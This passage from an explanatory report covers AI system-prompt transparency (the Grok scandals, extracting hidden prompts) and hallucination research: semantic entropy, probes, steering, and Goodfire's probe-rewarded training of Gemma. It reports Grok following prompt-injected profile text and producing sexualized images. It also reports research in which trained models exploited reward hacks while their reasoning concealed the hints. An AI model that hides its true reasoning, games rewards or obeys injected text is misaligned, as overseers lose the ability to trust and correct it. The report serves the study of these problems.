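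A later lawsuit suggests that people inside xAI may have been worried about the model. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reports that Kim had feared Grok could fuel discrimination and, after the Hitler posts, worked on reassessing its political bias and discriminatory tendencies. If Kim's allegations are true, xAI did not treat the problem as only a matter of Grok's instructions.

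### Repairing Grok 4 with a few sentences

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week as the July posts, and two new faults soon appeared. Asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's scandal, and answered with the Hitler name. Asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. Willison reproduced one such search, which looked for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

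By July 15 xAI had changed the prompts to address both faults and published the changes. It added an instruction that Grok's responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the second instruction, perhaps because users could still get around it.

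In this case outsiders could see the fault, read xAI's explanation and the exact fix, and ask Grok the same questions again to check whether the fix worked. They could not tell how often the faults occurred before or after the change, because xAI published no figures.

The fix also did not change the model's weights. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for xAI's. The new prompt tells the model not to act on this tendency but does not remove it. Companies that build products on Grok through the API write their own system prompts, and the behavior could return in those products unless the prompts include a similar instruction.

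### Checking the published prompt against the running one

The July posts exposed a weakness in how xAI published its prompts. The company updated its repository manually, so prompts could be missing because someone forgot or chose not to add them. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison called this process "clearly not adequate" and suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

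Outsiders can sometimes check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to print the one it is using. Chatbots can invent a prompt, so Willison asks in several ways and compares the answers. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, every attempt returned the same instructions, and he concluded that they were probably real. An invented prompt would probably vary between attempts. But this method can miss instructions that the software adds only in certain situations, such as when a bot reads a thread on X.

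Asking a model to reveal its prompt can give uncertain results. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to do so. Willison later noted two possibilities that nobody outside xAI could confirm or rule out: the display might have failed to show the text, and a prompt that another user obtained might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

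Proving that a hidden prompt exists is easier than recovering all of it. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 "current date" through OpenAI's API and got the correct date, although he had not supplied it and a model cannot learn today's date from its training. He then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the date in French. OpenAI was therefore adding text alongside his prompt. Another user extracted what appeared to be the rest of that text, including a setting for how long answers should be. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but could not confirm it.

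### What developers publish in 2026

In November 2025 *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. It found no comparable disclosure by OpenAI, Google or Meta. But the updates stopped that same month. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, in which xAI otherwise scored poorly, still gave the company credit for publishing its prompts, although the practice had apparently just lapsed. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI listed the last change to the prompt repository as November 18, 2025, although the company had updated several other repositories that summer. It had also released new models since that change, including Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with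 advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Outsiders have no good reason to assume that the published files still resemble the prompts in use, though they may.

Anthropic publishes its prompts more consistently. It has published those for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions, so readers can compare one model's instructions with the next. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab still publishing the prompts of its chat products. But the Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 comparison that the published versions did not cover the API and left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

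One passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 shows how such instructions can reduce hallucination. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Opus 5 could not have learned this in training, so the prompt includes the dates and an instruction to confirm them if asked. Because the prompt is public, users can see that Anthropic wrote Claude's account of the episode.

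OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's prompts, but anyone can read those of Codex, its programming tool. In April 2026 the Codex prompts included an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures unless clearly relevant. Such a specific instruction strongly suggests that the model had been bringing them up. Outsiders can thus learn of a fault in the weights from a published prompt, even when the developer has never announced it.

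For models with open weights, such as DeepSeek's, whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu did not disclose the prompts of their own hosted services in July 2025. Outsiders fill some of the gaps by collecting leaked prompts. One collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, includes texts for GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, though readers have to trust that the extracted texts are authentic.

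### Later Grok scandals

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated that Grok had made and posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

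This time the published prompt contained a relevant line, an instruction that the words "teenage" or "girl" in an image request do not necessarily imply someone underage. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this could make the model less likely to apply its rules against child abuse material, and might even draw its attention to the words. Both effects are plausible, though Salvaggio did not test them. The line would not explain why Grok undressed adult women. To explain that, Salvaggio points to decisions the prompt doesn't show, such as how the company selects training data, whether software secretly rewrites users' requests, and which finished images a filter blocks.

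If Salvaggio was quoting the GitHub repository, the line had been public for at least five weeks before the flood of images began. The repository's date also means that xAI did not publish any changes it made in response there.

The published prompt was even less useful in August 2026, when Grok made false accusations against Musk and called for his assassination. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the chatbot had repeated inflammatory text from users' profiles. Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it, to get the model to treat it as an instruction. The inflammatory text came from users, so it would not have appeared in any system prompt. A current prompt could at least have shown whether xAI had told Grok to treat text in profiles as untrusted, but the public copy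 was nine months old.

### The value of publishing a prompt

Supporters of publication argued mainly for transparency itself rather than promising fewer offensive posts. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, written after the May incident, defends a right to know what an AI is doing. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argues that owners will always build their values into these systems and that the public should be able to see those values. By that standard, publication helped in July. Reporters could quote a suspicious instruction within a day of the posts, and Willison could show that xAI's explanation relied on text it had never published, which nobody could have established without the repository.

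Publishing Grok's system prompts has a poor record of preventing harm. xAI published them only after a scandal, and it put the "politically incorrect" line into use without waiting for the public feedback it had invited. Public scrutiny may have discouraged worse instructions, but there is no evidence of this. In each known case, the correction came only after the offensive output.

Automatic publication, as Willison proposed, would have helped most in May, when an employee evaded xAI's internal review. The change would have become public as soon as it took effect, whether or not anyone at the company had approved it. In July, the abandoned instructions entered through software outside the prompt file, so outsiders would have needed to see all the instructions that reached the model, with users' private messages removed.

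## Testing a closed model through its API

Users who questioned Grok on X tested it by hand, one post at a time. Through an API, a researcher can automate this by sending thousands of requests, repeating a question as often as the budget allows, and changing one word to see how the output changes. Even without access to the weights or training data, these tests can expose some false answers and identify the words in a prompt that provoke abuse.

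### Measuring how much the answers vary

A model can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each token partly at random. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to detect what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail, such as the number that starts the random choices, can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might correctly name the protein KRAS G12C on one try and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next.

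The researcher first asks the same question ten times. A language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together if the question was about the capital of France. Finally, the researcher calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them:

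H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each group, which the standard version calculates from token probabilities. A "discrete" version instead uses each group's share of the ten answers as p, so it needs only text. Farquhar and colleagues devised it because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, and it worked about as well as the standard version.

Suppose a model says five times that a bridge opened in 1931, three times that it opened in 1932, and twice that it opened in 1937. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

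H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If all ten answers agree, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy H is 0. If all ten differ, H reaches its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30. A company could withhold any answer when H exceeds a chosen limit, or send the question to a search engine.

Without the sorting step, ten different phrasings of "Paris" would also score 2.30. But sorting can go wrong. In one published example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

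Longer texts need extra steps because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. A claim was more likely to be false if the new answers disagreed with it or with one another.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the sorting step and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

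### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives H = 0, the same value as if it had given the correct answer all ten times. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover these errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly repeated sampling fails to detect errors that a model makes consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's preferred answer and that answer was wrong. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. Larger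 models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be harder to detect by repeated sampling.

A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also fed one model's answers into another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. In one test, a probe on a larger model from a different developer scored 0.874 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.825 for a probe on the model that had written the answers. An outsider could do the same with a closed model's answers, because only the second model has to be open.

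Newer commercial models also repeat their errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. When a question produced a hallucination, all the sampled answers fell into one group from 39% of the time for ambiguous trivia to 99% for summaries of invented financial texts. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

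Part of that failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers whose numbers were close enough, whereas Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model whether two answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ only in a company name or a sum of money can produce nearly identical lists. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of grouping the answers scored 0.750 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for the standard method. The improvement did not carry over to GPT-4.1-mini, where the variant scored 0.468.

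Several newer detectors add token probabilities. One, TopK, combines the model's uncertainty at each token with the variation in its confidence across samples, and scored between 0.56 and 0.81 on GPT-5.4. A classifier that used both kinds of evidence led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs answers already marked true or false. No detector was best in every comparison, and most of the question sets had 200 questions or fewer, too few to tell the leading methods apart.

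*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on open models and also found that semantic entropy scored lower than some of the others. Semantic entropy used token probabilities here and scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering, with five samples per question. But a method that uses only text, checking whether the samples support or contradict the main answer, scored between 0.63 and 0.74. Some classifiers trained on activations did better still, though others did worse than the text-only methods.

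An uncertainty measure that detects one kind of hallucination well may not detect another. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty measures on three older open models. The tasks included answering from memory, staying within a supplied document, and declining questions about things that do not exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the measures' ranking changed substantially between tasks and models.

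### Remedies and the access they need

Detecting a doubtful answer does not correct it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing hallucination without retraining the model and compares methods by the access they require.

| Access needed | Remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Retrieval: add search results to the prompt | The results may be out of date or misleading |
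| Text only | Revision: check a draft against sources and edit it | An edit can change what the draft meant to say |
| Text only | Abstention: withhold answers that vary too much | The limit may not suit new kinds of questions |
| Token probabilities | Contrastive decoding: favor words that the supplied document makes more likely | Following a document more closely does not make the answer true if the document is wrong |
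| Activations | Steering: change the model's internal numbers as it runs | The effect depends on the examples used to design the change and on where it is applied |

API customers can use the first three remedies without knowing why the model was wrong. Retrieval can help a lot when the model lacks a recent fact. In one experiment that Huang cites, adding search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions that included changing facts and false premises. The grading was strict and covered every claim in the answer.

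Revision can make an answer better supported but less useful. Huang compares two editing systems that received the same evidence. The first raised the score for support by 12.9 points but fully preserved the meaning of only 16% of drafts. The second raised it by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning of 90%. The second is the better editor for most purposes, which a comparison of support scores alone would miss.

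A model that declines more questions gives fewer false answers but may also give fewer correct ones, a trade-off seen in Anthropic's factual test of Mythos 5.1.

Contrastive decoding works inside the loop that picks each token. In one version, the software calculates the probability of each candidate word w with the supplied document, p₊, and without it, p₋. It then ranks the candidates by

score(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

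where a and b set the strength of the effect. If the document names a new prime minister and the model remembers the old one, the new name gains. If the document contains a wrong date, the wrong date gains in the same way. The method needs the scores of many candidate words at every step and control over which one comes next, which is more than an API provides if it returns only the probability of the chosen token.

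### Finding the words that trigger toxic answers

Outsiders can test which part of a prompt makes toxic output more likely. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for the smallest set of words whose removal brings the rate of toxic answers below a chosen threshold. Their method uses only prompts and outputs, but they tested it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B.

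The program ran each prompt 100 times, and a separate classifier labeled every output as toxic or not. If more than 5 of the 100 outputs were toxic, the program replaced one word with underscores, ran the prompt another 100 times, and repeated this for every word. If replacing a word brought the number of toxic outputs below 5, that word counted as an explanation. The program then tried combinations of the remaining words. A 17-word prompt requires 1,800 outputs before the program tries any combinations.

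One such prompt was an unfinished sentence about the news site Breitbart and a call to fly the Confederate flag. Llama continued it with toxic text in 9 of 100 runs and OLMo in 6. Masking "Confederate" reduced OLMo's count to zero, but so did masking "call". Masking the opening word "Under" reduced Llama's count to zero.

Words like "call" and "Under" are not offensive, so the underscores may have lowered the rate simply by breaking up the sentence and leading the model to write something else. The search stopped after five explanations and reached that limit on every Llama prompt, which suggests that masking many different words had a similar effect. Chance could also explain some drops when the original rate is close to the threshold. If a prompt's true rate is 6 in 100, a second set of 100 runs of the unchanged prompt will fall below 5 more than a quarter of the time. The drops to zero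 are much less likely to be due to chance.

Goethals and colleagues then built new prompts from the words they had found. These produced toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the same toxic prompts and 0.6% for the original collection. With 100 new prompts in each group and widely varying results, the difference between 3.0% and 2.3% could easily be due to chance.

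A test on political slant gave stronger evidence that the method can guide a fix. The researchers had OLMo write articles from news headlines and identified the headline words most associated with right-leaning output. They then chose 100 new headlines that contained many of those words. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the share of right-leaning articles from 49.8% to 31.4%. Anyone with API access could make such changes and measure their effect.

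The explanation covers only the prompt, not why the model learned to react to a word. The method also misses any slant that stays the same whatever the prompt. Commercial models produce toxic text much less often than these small ones. If a prompt produces abusive text once in 10,000 runs, a researcher needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and far more to compare one wording with another.

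### What APIs return and permit

Companies decide how much information their APIs return, and their decisions change. GPT-4 at first returned no token probabilities but later did. Anthropic's API offered none in 2025. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one candidate per token when they requested five. Such a limit can matter, since raising the number of candidates from one to three improved TopK's score from 0.621 to 0.721 on one set of finance questions.

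Companies also differ in how much they show of a model's reasoning, the intermediate text that many newer models write before their final answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but switched to summaries for most users with Claude 4 that May. DeepSeek showed the full reasoning of its R1 model.

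To repeat a test on the same version of a model, researchers need to record the version's dated name, because OpenAI can point its general names to a newer version. Even dated versions eventually become unavailable, as happened to the GPT-3.5 versions used in the prime-number test. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but outsiders may still be unable to run them.

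Contracts also limit testing. OpenAI's terms prohibit reverse engineering and the use of its models' output to develop competing models. A test that sends thousands of requests for abusive text can look like misuse to the provider. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and legal action. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programs that give selected researchers free API credits, but the credits do not provide access to the weights or training data.

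### Why displayed reasoning is weak evidence

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned that influence.

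Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Its reasoning sometimes contained a made-up justification for the wrong answer instead.

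*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more encouraging results with harder hints, which a model could exploit only by working through several steps. The model's written reasoning almost always showed those steps. Written reasoning may be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. This advantage would shrink as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

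Many hallucinations and biased judgments do not require such steps. A model can give a false date immediately, and an applicant's name can affect a hiring model's output without being mentioned in it. Displayed reasoning can suggest a cause worth testing, but a cause it omits may still be present. Anthropic's researchers identified the influence of the hints by comparing answers with and without them. Outsiders can run this kind of experiment through an API even when the reasoning is hidden.

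## Hallucination and open weights: probes in Gemma 3

Researchers can sample a model through an API to see that its answers vary, but they have to look at its activations to find out why it answered at all. The developer can always see the activations, but outsiders need the weights, which Google publishes for its Gemma 3 models. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Gemma's activations to flag false claims and to train the model to correct them. However, the best account of how such claims arise comes from research on a closed model.

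### Why a model answers without the facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features, the patterns in its activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers traced how some features strengthen or suppress others as the model produces an answer. They found that Haiku declines to answer by default, because a user's question activates "can't answer" features that push it to say it lacks information. If the question is about someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it declines because it does not recognize the name.

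A model can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but lacks the facts. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the features that would have made the model decline, so it produced a plausible title instead.

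The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model said Batkin played chess. When they strongly suppressed the same kind of feature during the question about Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer. These experiments are better evidence that the features cause false answers than a correlation would be.

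The explanation still has gaps. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work. The study also explains only why Haiku failed to decline, not why it had no correct title to offer, which is a question about its training data.

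Only Anthropic could run this study on Haiku, because outsiders cannot see or change the model's activations.

### How to train a probe

Feature tracing takes hours of work per prompt, so it isn't practical for monitoring everyday use. A probe takes far less work because it doesn't have to explain the computation. It is trained on examples of true and false claims and the activations that accompanied them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing.

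Five open-weight models wrote long answers to questions about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and published sources. They were told to include as many specific details as possible, which gave them many chances to make things up. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labeled each entity as supported or unsupported. Unsupported entities counted as hallucinations, as did those it could not settle.

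The researchers recorded the activations for every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Their simplest probe turns those activations into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so an input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and an input of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until tokens in invented entities score high and other tokens score low, while the language model stays the same. The score for an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

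On long answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A stronger version, trained together with small additions to the model's own layers, scored 0.90. Both probes did about as well on a kind of medical question that was not in their training data. Like Tan and colleagues' probes, they also worked on text by other models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

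The probes are still too unreliable for most uses. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the best ones catch about 70% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, such a probe would flag 14 of the invented entities and 8 of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model and declining to answer whenever a token's score rose too high. Reducing hallucination meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

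Some of the errors come from the labels. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 sampled entities. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged. A probe trained on such labels learns some of the labeler's mistakes. The method also targets invented things, whereas many false statements, such as "Thomas Edison invented the telephone," link real things wrongly.

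Obeso and colleagues published their labeled answers, and other researchers soon used them. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained probes for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On long answers, a simple probe scored 0.90 and a small neural network 0.95, while the entropy of the model's token probabilities did no better than guessing. Their results table lists identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong.

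### Training Gemma to correct itself

A probe can flag a false claim, but it doesn't remove the claim from the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire study, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion weights, to deal with its own errors.

They started from about 20,000 of the prompts that Obeso and colleagues had assembled and had Gemma answer each one four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and checked them by web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%, and could not settle the rest. A typical answer made 65 claims, of which about 15 were unsupported. With these labels the researchers trained the probes for the following procedure:

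1. A probe marks each stretch of an answer that makes a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma looks at the flagged claim again, chooses to keep, correct or withdraw it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades withdrawals, each estimating the probability that the passage resolves the error.
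5. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded output more likely, adjusts Gemma's weights so that it writes more passages with high grades.

Before this training, Gemma succeeded in only 15% of its attempts to correct a false claim, as graded by Gemini. Its withdrawals were right more often, 69% of the time, because withdrawing a claim does not require knowing the right answer. A model that earned the same reward for either would probably learn to withdraw everything. The researchers therefore capped the reward for a withdrawal at 0.65 and steered training toward 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals.

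Using a probe to reward a model risks teaching it to satisfy the probe without becoming more accurate. For instance, the model might change its activations so that the probe gives wrong results. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The new model could therefore affect the probes' results only through what it wrote. They also used the frozen copy to check that each passage was readable and specific. The safeguard seems to have worked in this experiment, though Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might defeat it.

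When the finished system answers a question, the retrained model writes 32 possible responses to the first flagged claim. The system identifies the most common choice among them (usually to correct or withdraw the claim) and selects the highest-graded response that makes that choice. It inserts this response, which often begins with words like "actually, let me check that", after the claim, and the model continues writing from there.

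### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 new prompts, the full system left 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. The original averaged 17.5 false claims per answer. The retrained model averaged 15.8 with no corrections in its text, so retraining alone accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. With corrections in the text, the model made only 9.6 false claims per answer, which accounts for another 35 points. It went on to fix or withdraw 3.1 of those 9.6. However, it also "corrected" or withdrew 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, and the researchers count these as new errors. The net effect of the corrections themselves is worth the remaining 13 points:

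1 − (9.57 − 3.10 + 0.90) / 17.53 ≈ 0.58

Most of the improvement is thus a side effect. After a few corrections, the model writes more cautiously for the rest of the answer. It makes 59 claims instead of 64, and the share that are false falls from 28% to 16%. Prasad and colleagues suspect that the corrections change how the model represents the text so far, but they have not established the mechanism.

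The original Gemma made about 31% fewer errors with the same monitor and its own corrections in the text, even though it had not been trained to make them. A user who can read a model's activations can therefore get more than half of the benefit without changing the model's weights, provided that someone has already trained the probes.

The monitor has a precision of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the claims it flags are false, and a recall of 0.56, meaning that it catches 56% of the false claims. Of every 100 false claims the model writes with the system running, the monitor misses 44, and the model fixes about 12, withdraws 20 and mishandles 24, for example by correcting the wrong detail.

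Retraining also made the monitor's mistakes more harmful. Before retraining, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it kept almost none, probably because training never rewarded it for keeping a claim, so it learned to always change flagged claims.

In about 3% of answers, a bad correction spoiled the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected an invented detail about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrote that it was not familiar with any such case, then kept discussing the case and immediately retracting what it had written. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the retrained model performed about as well as the original. The largest drop was two points, on a broad exam-style test.

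### The price of grading and the choice of grader

Probes make this training affordable. For the first 300 training steps, Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost

32,768 grades per step × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 searches = $344,064

The probes did the same grading for about $3,818 in computing time, roughly a ninetieth of the price. This comparison excludes the cost of creating the grading probes, which were trained on some 660,000 corrections and withdrawals that Gemini had graded with web search. At the same price per search, those grades would have cost about $23,000. The saving is still large, and it grows if someone reuses the probes.

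Gemini's role is a more serious weakness. It labeled the claims that trained the monitor and graded the passages that trained the other probes. In the final evaluation, it also determined which claims were false and which corrections had worked, so the 58% is a reduction in claims that Gemini labeled false. If Gemini labels a true statement about an obscure court case false, the probes may learn to flag similar statements, Gemma may learn to withdraw them, and Gemini will then count each withdrawal as a success.

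Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report how often Gemini was wrong. A second evaluation by people, or by a model from another company, would make the result much more convincing.

Open weights make such a check possible in principle. Anyone can download the original Gemma, and the study describes its prompts, probes and training settings in detail. But the training ran on 128 Nvidia H200 chips, which few outside researchers could afford. A smaller team could more easily test the version without retraining, which needs only the original model and the probes. Goodfire changed only its own copy of Gemma, so people who download the model from Google still get the original, which makes 17.5 false claims per answer on these prompts.

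### Steering along a probe's direction

If false answers differ from true ones in a consistent way inside the model, it seems natural to correct them by changing the activations directly. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven open models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. They calculated the average activations for questions that a model got wrong and for questions that it got right. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. While the model answered a question, they replaced its activations h with

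h′ = h + a v

where a sets the strength of the push and whether it goes toward the wrong answers or away from them. They tried six values of a, from −3 to 3, on 500 trivia questions. In all seven models and at every strength, the push corrected 0% of the wrong answers. The result was the same when they applied it at the model's final layer instead of the layer where the probe worked best.

The probes were also mediocre detectors. Roy and colleagues compared them with output confidence, a simple measure calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

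| Model | Parameters | AUROC of probe | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

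Confidence did better than the probes in the five larger models, by up to 0.101. The paper's abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, which does not match its table. For short trivia answers, then, someone with only token probabilities from an API might detect errors as well as someone with the weights.

The steering test was narrow. Roy and colleagues changed the activations at one layer at a time and only at the last position before the model starts its answer, although a model has dozens of layers and computes new activations for every token it writes. As Huang explains in the review of training-free remedies, changing the state at the end of the prompt is a different intervention from changing it at each new token. A change at the end of the prompt affects later tokens only through their attention to that position. The intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. The correction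 rate of exactly zero suggests this, since even a random disturbance might be expected to turn an occasional wrong answer into a right one. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the intervention was badly placed or the direction accompanies errors without causing them.

Other steering experiments have had mixed results. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried three ways of choosing what to change in a model that answers medical questions, and compared them with controls such as random neurons. None of the three reduced hallucination. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) steered a web agent, a model that operates web pages and sometimes refers to page elements that do not exist. It counted the errors steering fixed and the correct outputs it broke, and found that the effect depended on the prompt's format.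 A direction that represented hallucination itself should work in either format.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) had more success with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models on which Roy and colleagues failed. Like them, it used the difference between two averages, here to shift the activations at one layer throughout the answer. Truthfulness scores rose or fell depending on the direction of the shift. Shifting along the weights of a trained probe instead had a weaker and less consistent effect. This was a pilot on one model and one dataset.

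In an older experiment that Huang cites, steering selected parts of LLaMA-7B raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text.

### Why detection is easier than correction

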